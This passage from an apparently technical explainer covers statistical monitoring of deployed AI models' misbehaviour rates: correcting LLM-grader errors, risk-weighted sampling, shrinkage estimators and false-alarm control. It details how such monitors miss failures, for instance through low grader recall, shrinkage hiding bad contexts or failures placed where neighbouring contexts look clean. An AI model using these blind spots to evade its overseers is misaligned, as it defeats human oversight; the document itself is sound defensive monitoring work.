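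Correcting grades with error rates measured on other material saves labeling, but it can make the estimate worse than leaving the grades uncorrected. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but uncorrected grades from one grader, Mistral Large, put it about 13 points behind. After a Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The grader was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model widened the interval, which then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead and so didn't show which model was more accurate.

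Two contexts can differ in the same way as these two models. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the grader is poor or its error rates differ between the groups being compared. Researchers sometimes have to assume that the error rates also hold for cases missing from the calibration data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to comparisons between human reviewers, although its calibration data contained no such comparisons. It calls this assumption plausible but untested.

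Even with a good grader, the formula can give negative rates for small contexts. In the invented example, about 1,200 ordinary contexts have no flags. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, the formula gives each of them a true rate of −0.11%. Ravikumar also got negative values for three of the four corrected movie rates, using a human-labeled sample that contained only three movies missing from the catalog. Setting negative estimates to zero would remove the impossible values, but it would raise the average across all contexts.

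### Why no correction can rescue a grader that never flags

Missed failures are harder to find than false positives because they leave no flags to check. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed AI agent that takes food and drink orders, using English and Mandarin conversations for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated the conversations, which had five to nine user turns and covered 34 kinds of situation, such as dietary restrictions and cancellations. A model graded each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalization, and a separate automatic gate decided whether it passed. People then reviewed the full transcripts and the agent's tool calls.

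In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the gate had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 distinct defects, and the gate had flagged nothing. Because these counts are small, the recall estimates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 6% to 55% for the first batch and 0% to 14% for the second.

The grading model detected more problems than these figures show. It wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart. The model had no category for such problems, so it filed 113 of them under brand voice. The gate did not use the model's scores anyway, because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Much of the low recall therefore came from how the developers had set up the grading. Zhang and colleagues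 suggest adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate, but have not tested this.

When there are no flags, the numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is the negative of the false positive rate. If the grader is better than chance, the corrected rate is then zero or negative, whatever the recall. If the grader never flags anything, recall and the false positive rate are both zero, so the formula gives 0/0. Any true rate would then produce no flags, so only independent evidence, such as human review, can narrow down the true rate.

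Even when a grader flags something, low recall leaves the true rate very uncertain. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a flag rate of 10% would imply a true rate of 29% to 56% if recall were around 20%. They treat this as an illustration because they assumed the false positive rate and measured recall by kinds of problem instead of by conversations.

Low recall in a single context can hide a serious failure there. In the invented example, suppose the model misbehaves in 2% of one context's conversations. If recall there falls from 90% to 20%, the average number of flags, including false positives, drops from about 9.5 to about 2.5, and the chance of an alarm drops from almost certain to 46%. If the grader caught none of the bad conversations, people would have to read about 150 randomly chosen conversations from that context to have a 95% chance of seeing a bad one.

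Human reviewers miss failures too. When two people independently reviewed 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 in common. The gate's true recall may therefore be even lower than its measured recall.

### Choosing which conversations to grade

In the invented example, the company has graded all one million conversations. If it could grade only 10,000, a random sample would contain about 11 flags. The company could find more by picking suspicious conversations with a risk score that takes little compute, but it would have to adjust the counts for that selection.

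Suppose the tenth of the traffic with the highest risk scores contains 900 of the 1,120 flags that full grading would produce. If the company grades 5,000 conversations from this risky tenth and 5,000 from the rest, it finds about 46 flags. That is a rate of 0.46%, about four times the 0.112% that full grading would give. To correct this, the company weights each graded conversation by the number it stands for, which is 20 in the risky tenth and 180 in the rest. The 45 or so flags from the risky tenth then count as 900, and the one or two from the rest count as 220 on average, for the correct total of 1,120.

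| Graded from the risky tenth | Graded from the rest | Average flags found | Weights | Typical error in the estimated flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 11 | 100 and 100 | 30% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 46 | 20 and 180 | 21% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 81 | 11 and 900 | 41% |

The last design finds the most flags but gives the worst estimate. About four times in five, the 1,000 conversations from the rest contain no flag, so the estimate is too low. When they contain one, it counts as 900 flags and makes the estimate far too high.

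A common check for such skewed weights is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It is 10,000 for the first design, about 6,100 for the second and about 1,200 for the third. It shouldn't be the only check, because it falls from the first design to the second even though the estimate improves.

Dobi and colleagues describe how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to policy-violating content, using risk-weighted sampling that has run daily in production for over a year. Each day, the system samples items with probability roughly proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score. A small added constant keeps every item's probability above zero. A language model labels the sampled items, and the system divides each item's contribution by its probability of selection. The risk score affects which items the model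 labels but is never used as a label.

In three policy areas, this method found 6 to 11 times as many violating items per label as sampling by views alone. The danger shown in the table also appeared in a simulation, where using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations. Making the score less accurate left the estimates essentially unbiased but widened the interval by up to 63%.

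Pinterest stores how many views each sampled item got from each country or part of the product, so it can calculate a rate for any of these segments without drawing a new sample. But each segment still gets only its share of the labels. Dobi and colleagues list typical daily samples of 10,000 to 100,000 items, which can reveal weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's overall rate. A segment with 0.05% of the views, the same share as one context in the invented example, would get around 50 of 100,000 labels.

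The system alerts an on-call employee when a rate changes by more than a set amount from week to week. Because grader errors tend to inflate rare rates, Pinterest initially treats an unexpected rise as suspect. It labels the same items again, and policy experts review the flagged items that influence the estimate most. If the grader is at fault, Pinterest measures its error rates again, applies the Rogan–Gladen correction and recalculates the affected days. Otherwise it usually publishes uncorrected rates, but Dobi and colleagues suggest correcting them once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. Rechecking the labels helps show whether the grader or the content has changed. At MagicSchool, an upgrade to the model behind one grader cut the share of answers that passed a factual accuracy check from 97% to 11% in a single day, but Rohlfs and colleagues found that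 the answers themselves had not become worse.

Stratified importance sampling guards against a poor risk score. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divide the data into groups, called strata, and give each group a number of labels proportional to its size. Within each group, they favor items with high risk scores and reweight the results. They then average the groups' estimated error rates, weighted by group size. Because each group's number of labels is fixed, a misleading score can't draw most of the labels into one part of the data.

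On a company dataset with an error rate of 0.44% and a budget of 500 labels, combining risk weighting with stratification cut the mean squared error to about a sixth of that of random sampling. Risk weighting alone cut it to about a quarter, and stratification alone to about two fifths. On a breast cancer dataset, risk weighting alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but the combination did better. On images of handwritten digits with 80 labels, however, risk weighting alone was more accurate than the combination. The combination can lose its advantage when the risk score is a poor match for the real errors or the groups have similar error rates.

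The method is designed to estimate the overall rate accurately and reveals little about small contexts. It allocates labels in proportion to group size, so 500 labels across 2,000 equal contexts would give each a quarter of a label, which the algorithm rounds down to zero. In their experiments, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro merged very small groups with others, which would dilute a local failure. A company could instead guarantee every context a minimum number of labels, but even 10,000 labels would provide only five per context.

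## Borrowing data from similar contexts: small area estimation and shrinkage

In the invented example, each context has only 500 conversations, but the company has a million in total. The rates in other contexts are some guide to the rate to expect in any one of them. Small area estimation, a branch of survey statistics, uses this idea to estimate rates for groups that have too little data of their own. Its main method is shrinkage, which moves the noisy estimate from a context's own data toward the rates in similar contexts, and moves it further when the context has less data.

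Governments need these methods because they want local figures from national surveys. Survey designers usually aim for accuracy in larger areas, so a county may have only a handful of respondents. In the early 1990s, for example, the US Congress required the Secretary of Commerce to publish poverty estimates for counties and school districts at least every two years (Datta and Ghosh, 2012, *Small Area Shrinkage Estimation*).

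### The Fay–Herriot model

Robert Fay and Roger Herriot of the US Census Bureau published the best-known model in 1979, to estimate incomes in small places. Applied to contexts, it has two parts:

direct estimate = true rate + sampling error

true rate = predicted rate + context effect

The sampling error is the part of the direct estimate that comes from chance. Its variance is D, which gets smaller as a context gains conversations. The context effect is the amount by which a context really differs from its prediction, and A is the variance of these effects between contexts. The model assumes that both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The estimate with the lowest expected squared error is then a weighted average:

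estimate = weight × direct estimate + (1 − weight) × predicted rate

weight = A / (A + D)

Suppose the company in the invented example compares only its 20 languages, which have 50,000 conversations each. At a flag rate of 0.1%, D is 0.001 / 50,000, or 0.00000002. If true rates differ between languages with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, A is 0.00000004 and each language's own data gets a weight of two thirds. A language with 80 flags has a direct estimate of 0.16%, which shrinks toward 0.1% and becomes 0.14%. With the same A, a context of 500 conversations would have a D 100 times as large, and its own data would get a weight of about 2%.

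The company doesn't know A, but it can estimate it from the scatter of the direct estimates. If those estimates differ no more than sampling error would explain, A is close to zero, and every context gets roughly its predicted rate. But the scatter depends only on the sum of A and D. As Datta and Ghosh point out, users of the model therefore have to treat D as known, and in practice they usually take it from a smoothed estimate.

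In 1956 Charles Stein showed that a suitable shrinkage estimator of three or more averages has a lower expected total squared error than the separate averages, whatever the true values are. Fay and Herriot adapted the idea to areas with different amounts of data. The error for an individual area can still increase, because Stein's guarantee covers only the total.

### Which contexts count as similar

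Each context's estimate shrinks toward its predicted rate. According to Datta and Ghosh, early methods used an overall average as the prediction, such as the state average for a county. Later methods used a regression on covariates, which are known characteristics of each area, often from administrative records. For a chatbot, the covariates could be language, topic, product and typical conversation length. If tax questions have a flag rate of 0.3% across all languages, the estimate for Portuguese tax questions should move toward about 0.3% rather than the overall rate of 0.1%.

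Covariates can also account for some of the grader's mistakes. If the grader misreads villains' lines in every kind of fiction, a covariate for fiction raises the predicted rate for crime fiction, so crime fiction no longer stands out. But the same covariate would conceal a real failure that affected all fiction. The company should therefore check the regression's coefficients as well as the contexts that differ from its predictions.

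The Fay–Herriot model is an area-level model, meaning it uses one summary figure for each area. A unit-level model uses the individual records. For a chatbot, it would predict whether each conversation receives a flag from that conversation's length, product and so on, and add an effect for its context. This helps when contexts contain different mixes of conversations. If long conversations get more flags everywhere, the model can adjust for length so that a context doesn't look bad just because it has many of them. Individual records can also be used to estimate the sampling variance separately. The drawback is that the model is larger and has to process every conversation.

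### Why rare flags need a gamma–Poisson model

The normal distribution is a reasonable approximation when a language has 50 flags, but not when a context has 500 conversations and a true rate of 0.1%, which gives an expected count of half a flag. In that case, a normal distribution with the right variance would put about a quarter of direct estimates below zero.

A worse problem arises if the company calculates D separately from each context's own flags. A context with no flags then has a D of zero, so its direct estimate of 0% gets full weight, even though such contexts are the least informative. The worst context, with ten flags, has a D of about 0.00004. If A is 0.000001, its direct estimate gets a weight of about 2%, and shrinkage lowers the estimate from 2% to 0.15%.

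A better model for rare flags treats the number of flags as a Poisson count and the true rates as draws from a gamma distribution, which allows only positive values. A Gamma(a, b) distribution has a mean of a / b and a variance of a / b². Here it serves as the prior, a description of how true rates vary before anyone looks at a particular context's count. After k flags in n conversations, the updated distribution, called the posterior, is

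Gamma(a + k, b + n)

and its mean is (a + k) / (b + n). The prior therefore has the same effect as adding a flags and b conversations to the context's data.

In the invented example, the company might choose Gamma(1, 1000), which has a mean of 0.1%. For a context with five flags in 500 conversations, the estimate is

(1 + 5) / (1,000 + 500) = 0.4%

instead of the direct estimate of 1%. A context with no flags gets an estimate of 0.07% instead of zero. The weight on the direct estimate is n / (b + n), or one third. The Fay–Herriot formula gives the same weight, since A is 0.000001 and D, calculated at the average rate, is 0.000002. The gamma–Poisson model keeps the logic of A / (A + D) but replaces the bell curves with distributions that suit rare events.

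### When shrinkage hides the bad context

A context with ten flags in 500 has a direct estimate of 2%. With the same prior, the estimate becomes (1 + 10) / 1,500, or 0.73%. If the true rate is 2%, shrinkage has hidden most of the problem in the kind of context the company is looking for. Suppose the company investigates every context with an estimate of at least 1%. A context would need 14 flags to be investigated, and one with a true rate of 2% has only a 14% chance of getting that many.

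This is the main objection to using shrinkage for monitoring. Part of the reply is that shrinkage doesn't change the ranking of contexts with the same size and prior. Ten flags still give a higher estimate than five, so a company that investigates the highest estimates first will investigate the same contexts as before.

The rest of the reply is that the prior was wrong. Gamma(1, 1000) gives a probability of about two in a billion to a rate above 2%, so it practically rules out the contexts the company fears. A better prior allows for two groups. Let 99% of contexts come from Gamma(1, 1000) and 1% from Gamma(1, 50), a bad group with an average rate of 2%. The posterior then combines the estimates for the two groups, weighted by how probable it is that the context belongs to each. With a prior share p for the bad group,

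probability of bad group = p × P(k | bad) / [p × P(k | bad) + (1 − p) × P(k | ordinary)]

where P(k | bad) and P(k | ordinary) are the probabilities of k flags in each group. For these two gamma distributions and 500 conversations, they are (1/11) × (10/11)^k and (2/3) × (1/3)^k. The results in the invented example are:

| Flags in 500 | Direct estimate | Single gamma prior | Two-group prior | Probability of bad group |
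|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 0.27% | 0.28% | 3% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.40% | 0.52% | 17% |
| 7 | 1.4% | 0.53% | 1.09% | 61% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.73% | 1.96% | 97% |

The estimate for a context with three flags, which are usually due to chance, still shrinks by more than half, while the estimate for a context with ten flags hardly shrinks. There is a 3% probability that a context with ten flags is ordinary. This probability is the context's local false discovery rate, which also appears in methods for limiting false alarms.

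These probabilities depend on the prior. If the company assumed that only 0.1% of contexts were bad, the probability for ten flags would fall from 97% to 76%. The assumed spread of ordinary rates matters even more. In the invented example, about four in five contexts with five flags are bad, but the table gives them a probability of only 17%. This is because every ordinary context in the example has a rate of exactly 0.1%, while Gamma(1, 1000) gives about one ordinary context in 150 a rate above 0.5%. A prior with a narrower spread of ordinary rates would give a much higher probability.

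Shrinkage changes the order of contexts mainly when they differ in size. Under direct estimates, a context with one flag in 20 conversations (5%) ranks above one with ten flags in 500 (2%). With the two-group prior, the small context's estimate drops to about 0.45% and the larger one's is 1.96%, so the larger one ranks higher. In real traffic, where many contexts are tiny, this reordering could keep a company from spending most of its time on contexts with a single flag.

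### How drug regulators use two gamma distributions

Drug regulators have used this approach for decades. *Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999), by the statistician William DuMouchel, applied it to reports of side effects sent to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table covered 1,398 drugs and 952 adverse events, or about 1.3 million combinations. The counts totaled 4.9 million, but most combinations had a count of zero or one.

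DuMouchel first calculated the count expected for each combination if drugs and events were unrelated. If a drug accounts for 1% of all reports and an event for 2%, the expected count is 0.02% of the total. The model then treats the observed count as Poisson with mean E × λ, where E is the expected count and λ is the ratio to be estimated. A λ of 5 means that the combination is five times as common as expected.

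The prior for λ is a mixture of two gamma distributions, with two parameters for each distribution and a fifth for the share of combinations that belong to the first. DuMouchel chose the values that made the whole table of counts most probable. This approach is called empirical Bayes because it estimates the prior from the data. A company with 2,000 contexts could do the same instead of guessing that 1% are bad. Working with ratios would also let it use a different background rate for each context, based on language and topic.

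In a white paper on its data mining, the FDA shows how strong the shrinkage can be. When the expected count for a drug-event combination is very small, a single report can be 10,000 times that count, but the method reduces this ratio to a score close to 1. Four reports can produce a clear signal much more easily. The FDA also calculates a 90% interval for each score, so analysts can look for combinations where even the lower limit is high.

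The method has helped find real problems. The first vaccine safety signal that FDA detected by this method alone was of fever-related seizures in young children after the 2010–11 Fluzone flu vaccine. The agency had set the threshold and other details of the analysis in advance. In another analysis, it compared propylthiouracil and methimazole, two thyroid drugs that doctors had used interchangeably for children for over 60 years. Propylthiouracil had higher scores for severe liver injury, especially in patients aged 17 or younger. But a high score doesn't show that a drug caused the harm, so the agency follows up with case reviews and other evidence.

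For chatbots as for drugs, a bad combination raises its own expected count because it contributes to the totals used to calculate that count. Suppose a context with ten flags in the invented example is the only bad one in its language and topic. Using the totals for that language and topic raises its expected count from 0.5 to about 1, so it appears to have about 10 times the expected number of flags instead of 20 times. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2025), in *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance for Simultaneous Signal Detection*, propose calculating expected counts from reference drugs and events that they assume have no unusual association. They prove that this is more accurate when the associations in the table are strong enough.

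Fitting the two gamma distributions can also be difficult. Tan and colleagues found that openEBGM (2023), a free software package for DuMouchel's method, could give unstable results depending on the starting values. Two distributions may be too few. In the invented example, the bad contexts have rates of 0.6% and 2%, and one distribution has to cover both. Tan and colleagues' preferred method starts with up to 100 gamma distributions and removes those the data don't support.

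### Horseshoe priors

Another way to protect unusual contexts is to give each one its own amount of shrinkage. The standard Fay–Herriot model uses one A for all contexts, so two contexts with the same D shrink by the same proportion even if one is close to its prediction and the other is far from it. In the invented example, the 20 bad contexts account for 99% of the variance among all 2,000 contexts. A single A based on that variance would give every direct estimate a weight of about 46%. That is too much for the ordinary contexts, which differ only by chance, and too little for the bad ones.

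Nishina, Onizuka and Hashimoto (2026), in *Global-local shrinkage priors for modeling random effects*, describe how statisticians have tried to solve this problem. One approach, from 2015, divides areas into those that need an effect of their own and those that don't, much like the two groups of contexts above. Since 2018, researchers have also used the horseshoe prior, which has no fixed groups. It replaces A with

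τ² × λᵢ²

where τ is a scale shared by all areas and λᵢ is a separate scale for area i (not the ratio in DuMouchel's model). The shared scale can be small, so that most areas shrink strongly. The separate scales have a heavy-tailed distribution, which allows a few of them to be very large. The share of an area's deviation that shrinkage removes is D / (D + τ²λᵢ²). Under the prior, this share is likely to be near 0 or near 1, and a graph of its distribution looks like a horseshoe.

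The difference is greatest for extreme values. With a normal distribution, shrinkage removes a fixed proportion of every deviation, so the amount removed keeps growing as the direct estimate becomes more extreme, whereas with a horseshoe prior that amount eventually approaches zero. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (Bhadra and Polson, 2026) proves this for the Fay–Herriot model and tests the prior on a simulated seven-by-seven grid of areas. Six randomly chosen areas had large effects, and the rest followed the prediction. Over 100 repetitions, the horseshoe's mean squared error was 42% of the direct estimate's, compared with 66% for standard shrinkage and 69% for a method that pulls each area toward its neighbors. Its 95% intervals were also the shortest and contained the true value 97% of the time.

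The horseshoe's advantage depended on a few areas being very different from the rest. When effects varied smoothly across the grid, the neighbor-based method's error was 28% of the direct estimate's, compared with 35% for the horseshoe. When every area had a moderate effect of its own, standard shrinkage did best, at 38% compared with 43% for the horseshoe. In another test with six unusual areas, the methods were about equally accurate when the effects were no larger than the noise in the noisier areas. The horseshoe became more accurate than the others as the effects grew, and for the largest effects the neighbor-based method's error was 2.5 times the horseshoe's. The horseshoe therefore protects the estimate of a severe local failure from shrinkage but does little for a weak one.

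Bhadra and Polson also ranked areas by how little the horseshoe shrank them. A randomly chosen unusual area ranked above a randomly chosen ordinary one about 95% of the time. That is accurate enough to produce a useful shortlist from 49 areas. It would be much less helpful in the invented example, where a typical bad context would rank below about 5% of the 1,980 ordinary ones, or 99 contexts. The simulation also used normally distributed data, and 12% of its areas were unusual. Bhadra and Polson leave models for other kinds of data to future work, so their figures may not apply to contexts with zero or one flag.

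A context can be unusual in only one respect. For example, a model might be sycophantic in relationship advice but no more likely than usual to give dangerous medical instructions there. Earlier horseshoe models for several measurements gave each area one scale, so relaxing the shrinkage for one measurement relaxed it for all of them. Nishina and colleagues give every measurement in every area its own scale. A company that tracks several types of misbehavior could use this design to keep a context's high estimate for one type while still shrinking the noise in the others.

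### Contexts made by crossing attributes

When contexts are combinations of attributes, the attributes they share help determine which ones are similar. For example, tax questions in Portuguese share a language with other Portuguese questions and a topic with tax questions in other languages. AI fairness researchers face the same problem when they measure a system's accuracy for combinations of sex, age and race.

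*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 5,000 diabetes patients are divided into 32 intersectional subgroups. Eight of the subgroups had fewer than ten patients, and nearly half had fewer than 25. Analysts often leave such small groups out or merge them into an "other" category.

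Herlihy and colleagues instead fit one regression to the direct estimates for all groups. It has a term for each attribute and each combination of attributes, and a penalty that keeps the terms small unless the data support them. Without the penalty, the regression would reproduce the direct estimates, and increasing it pulls the estimates together until every group gets the same one. On the diabetes data and a set of speech recordings, the method was considerably more accurate than direct estimates, especially for small groups. The researchers also tested whether simpler versions of the regression fit the data, which can show whether a difference comes from one attribute or from a combination.

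Later in 2024, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, replaced the penalized regression with a prior that adds effects together. For contexts defined by language and topic, it would be

true rate = baseline + shared effect + language effect + topic effect + combination effect

To set how much each kind of effect can vary, SureMap minimizes Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates an estimator's squared error without needing the true values. With two attributes, it has only four such settings, even if the attributes combine to form 2,000 contexts. Khodak and colleagues found that it was always competitive with strong earlier methods and substantially better in some tests with crossed attributes.

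SureMap can also combine summary statistics from several customers who use the same model. This improved accuracy in every setting tested, and data from one additional customer was enough to help. This suggests that a company monitoring one product could learn from other products that use its model, even when their traffic is different.

Both methods work best when language and topic have separate effects. If a model does badly in Portuguese generally, all 100 Portuguese contexts provide evidence of it. But if it fails only on Portuguese tax questions, only the combination effect can capture the failure. SureMap gives all combination effects the same variance, so it has the same difficulty with a single extreme context as the standard Fay–Herriot model. It also assumes that individual results have the same variance in every group, which is a poor fit for rare flags because results in a context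 with a 2% flag rate have about 20 times the variance of results in one with a 0.1% rate.

### Combining shrinkage with human labels

These methods estimate flag rates, so the grader's mistakes affect their estimates. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) combines shrinkage with prediction-powered inference, which uses human labels to adjust a grader's average. One of the paper's motivating examples is estimating the share of spiral galaxies in different parts of the sky from a few human labels and many machine predictions for each part.

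Applied to contexts, the method would have two steps. First, it adjusts each context's flag rate by the average difference between human labels and the grader's verdicts in that context. This removes the grader's bias on average, but the result is noisy if there are few labels. To reduce the noise, the method gives the grader less weight in contexts where its verdicts are less informative. Second, it shrinks the adjusted estimate toward the context's unadjusted flag rate. It uses data from all contexts to decide how much to shrink, and shrinks more when the grader is accurate. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Li and Ignatiadis found that the method was more accurate than both direct estimates and prediction-powered estimates without shrinkage.

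Rare flags limit what the first step can do. If people labeled 20 random conversations in each context of the invented example, only about one ordinary context in 50 would have a flagged conversation among its 20, so the labels would seldom reveal a false flag. The second step can also bring back an error that the labels revealed. If the grader works well in most contexts but misreads crime fiction, the method may shrink the crime fiction estimate toward the grader's inflated flag rate. Li and Ignatiadis assume that the separate problems are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known in advance distinguishes one from another, so a company that already knows its grader is worse at fiction should handle fiction separately.

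### Hierarchical models of language-model evaluations

Researchers have also begun to use shrinkage when testing language models before release. They use hierarchical statistical models, in which test questions belong to tasks, tasks belong to broader subjects, and estimates at each level draw on the levels above. Statisticians call this partial pooling because the estimates fall between those from analyzing each group separately and those from combining all the groups.

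Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, uses a hierarchical model at the UK AI Security Institute to decide when a test has produced enough data. Testing stops when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width. Under the model, this interval contains the true value with 97% probability. With a width of five percentage points, the rule removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials in nine settings, and the average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

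Low rates need more caution, because a test could stop before a rare event has occurred. When the estimated rate falls below 1%, Pilditch's method multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit, so the interval has to be narrower than one percentage point. That width is still ten times the background rate in the invented example, so a monitoring team would need a much stricter limit. The lowest score in the nine settings was about 5%, and Pilditch tested the extra safeguard separately.

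Similar prompts create another problem because they may succeed or fail together. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts by the similarity of their embeddings and estimated one success rate for each group. They tested the method on two small language models, using four sets of adversarial prompts, which are designed to provoke failures. The method reduced the mean absolute error of predictions by 4% to 73%. The usual calculations overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

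In deployed traffic, one persistent user can have the same effect. If ten flags carried only as much information as two independent ones, the 97% probability in the two-group calculation would be far too high. A company should therefore count users or distinct requests as well as flags before applying a gamma–Poisson model. Llewellyn and colleagues' solution is less suitable for finding narrow failures because it gives every prompt in a group the same success rate, which would dilute a failure that affects only a few prompts.

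### What happens when contexts are not alike

All these methods assume that other contexts are informative about the one in question. In *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing*, Yavuz and Kaplan (2026) tested what happens when that assumption is less accurate. They simulated results from a US mathematics test for 13- and 14-year-olds and estimated average scores for racial and ethnic groups within states. Each group had a sample of fewer than 62 students, the minimum for official publication. One condition used the ten states most similar to the national pattern, and the other used the ten least similar.

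One study compared a standard hierarchical model with one that can borrow more information across states for some relationships than for others. For instance, if parental education has a similar effect in all states but racial gaps differ, the second model can borrow more when estimating the effect of education than when estimating racial gaps.

| Model | States | 95% intervals that contained the true average | Average absolute error, in test points |
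|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Similar | 72% | 5.2 |
| Standard | Dissimilar | 50% | 7.5 |
| Adaptive | Similar | 93% | 10.8 |
| Adaptive | Dissimilar | 93% | 10.7 |

The standard model's estimates were more accurate than the adaptive model's in both conditions, but its intervals were much too narrow. Among the dissimilar states, they missed the true average half the time. The adaptive model's intervals were reliable. A company that compared the models only on average error would choose the standard one, and could then dismiss a bad context because the interval wrongly excluded high rates.

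A company can check for some violations of the assumption in its own data. In the invented example, an average of about five of the 2,000 contexts have ten or more flags. Gamma(1, 1000) predicts an average of only 0.03 such contexts, while the two-group prior predicts about eight. The discrepancy shows that the Gamma prior leaves out a group of high-rate contexts. The check is weaker when only one context is bad, or when bad contexts have rates only slightly above the background. It also can't show that a particular context resembles its neighbors, and someone deliberately hiding a failure can choose a context whose neighbors all look clean.

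### Why lower average error does not mean better detection

Most of the studies above judge methods by their average error over all groups. SureMap's tests use mean absolute error, and Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage minimizes mean squared error. Average error suits a published table of rates, where every group matters. In monitoring, nearly all contexts are ordinary, so a method can lower its average error by estimating those more accurately, even if its estimates for the few bad contexts get worse.

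The invented example shows how far the two goals can diverge. This table compares four ways to estimate the rates, with the direct estimate's squared error set to 1:

| Method | Error averaged over all 2,000 contexts | Error in the ten 2% contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 1 | 1 |
| Report 0.1% for every context | 0.86 | 9.0 |
| Single gamma prior | 0.49 | 4.1 |
| Two-group prior | 0.26 | 1.4 |

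Reporting 0.1% for every context, regardless of the data, would give a lower average error than using the direct estimates, but it would never find a bad context. The single gamma prior cuts the average error in half but quadruples the error in the worst contexts. The two-group prior has by far the lowest average error, but it is less accurate than the direct estimate for contexts with a rate of 2%.

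Real data show a similar conflict. Bhadra and Polson analyzed lip cancer in 56 Scottish districts, where rates vary smoothly across the map. They hid the rates of some districts and predicted them from the others. The neighbor-based method had a mean squared error of 0.42, compared with 0.83 for the horseshoe, which did slightly worse than using one average for all districts. But the horseshoe left the most unusual districts almost unshrunk, including three with more than three times the expected rate, whereas the neighbor-based method pulled such districts toward the rest. The neighbor-based method is therefore the better choice for an agency that wants an accurate map, though the horseshoe would be more informative for finding exceptional districts.

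Better estimates can also bring little improvement in detection. In Tan and colleagues' simulations of drug reports, their flexible priors estimated the strength of associations better than nearly all existing methods, but were only comparable to or better than the alternatives at deciding which associations were real. Shrinkage can't improve detection among contexts with the same size and background rate, because every sensible prior ranks them by their number of flags. It helps with detection when contexts differ in size or expected rate, and it gives more realistic estimates of how bad the selected contexts are.

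A company choosing between these methods should therefore test detection directly. It could add artificial flags to a few randomly chosen contexts, at the rate a real failure would produce, and check how often each method ranks those contexts near the top. Repeating this with different rates and context sizes would show which failures shrinkage makes easier or harder to find.

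## Limiting the share of false alarms

Shrinkage gives the company better estimates and a ranking of contexts, but the company still has to decide how far down the ranking to raise alarms. In the invented example, a threshold of three flags produced about 44 alarms, of which 28 were false. A stricter threshold can limit either the chance of raising any false alarm or the share of alarms that are false.

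### Bonferroni: avoiding any false alarm

The family-wise error rate is the probability of raising at least one false alarm among all the tests in an audit. In the invented example, a threshold of three flags makes it practically 100%. Researchers control this rate in fields such as clinical trials and particle physics, where even one false claim is unacceptable, according to *The Bottom-Up Approach for Powerful Testing with FWER Control* (Karmakar, Heller and Rosset, 2025).

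The simplest way to control it is the Bonferroni rule:

1. Choose the highest acceptable family-wise error rate, such as 5%.
2. Divide it by the number of contexts tested.
3. Raise an alarm for every context whose p-value is no higher than the result.

The rule works whether or not the tests are independent, because the separate chances of a false alarm add up to no more than the chosen rate. With 2,000 contexts, the cutoff is 0.05 / 2,000, or 0.000025. Five flags have a p-value of 0.00017 and six have a p-value of 0.000014, so the company needs six flags. On average, it finds about nine of the ten 2% contexts and one of the ten 0.6% contexts.

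Holm's method is a slightly less strict version. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 2,000, the next with 0.05 / 1,999 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its cutoff. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, the audit of a moderation system, applied this method to the gaps between all pairs of subgroups. Testing only the largest gap would have ignored that the researchers had picked it for being the largest. With thousands of contexts, Holm's method makes almost no difference. After ten alarms the cutoff is 0.05 / 1,990, and the company still needs six flags.

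The Bonferroni correction becomes stricter as the company adds contexts. With 10,000 contexts of 500 conversations each, it would require seven flags in a context, and the chance of finding a context with a 2% rate would fall from 93% to 87%.

### Benjamini–Hochberg: limiting the false share

A monitoring team can usually tolerate a few false alarms if most of its alarms are real. If R is the number of alarms and V is the number of false ones, the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of V / R, counting the ratio as zero when there are no alarms. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed limiting this rate instead of the family-wise error rate. One intended use was screening, such as testing many chemicals as potential drugs, where too many false leads would burden follow-up research. Monitoring is similar, since someone has to read conversations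 after every alarm.

The Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the highest acceptable FDR, q.
2. Sort the p-values of all m contexts from smallest to largest.
3. Find the largest rank i whose p-value is at most (i / m) × q.
4. Raise alarms for the contexts ranked 1 to i.

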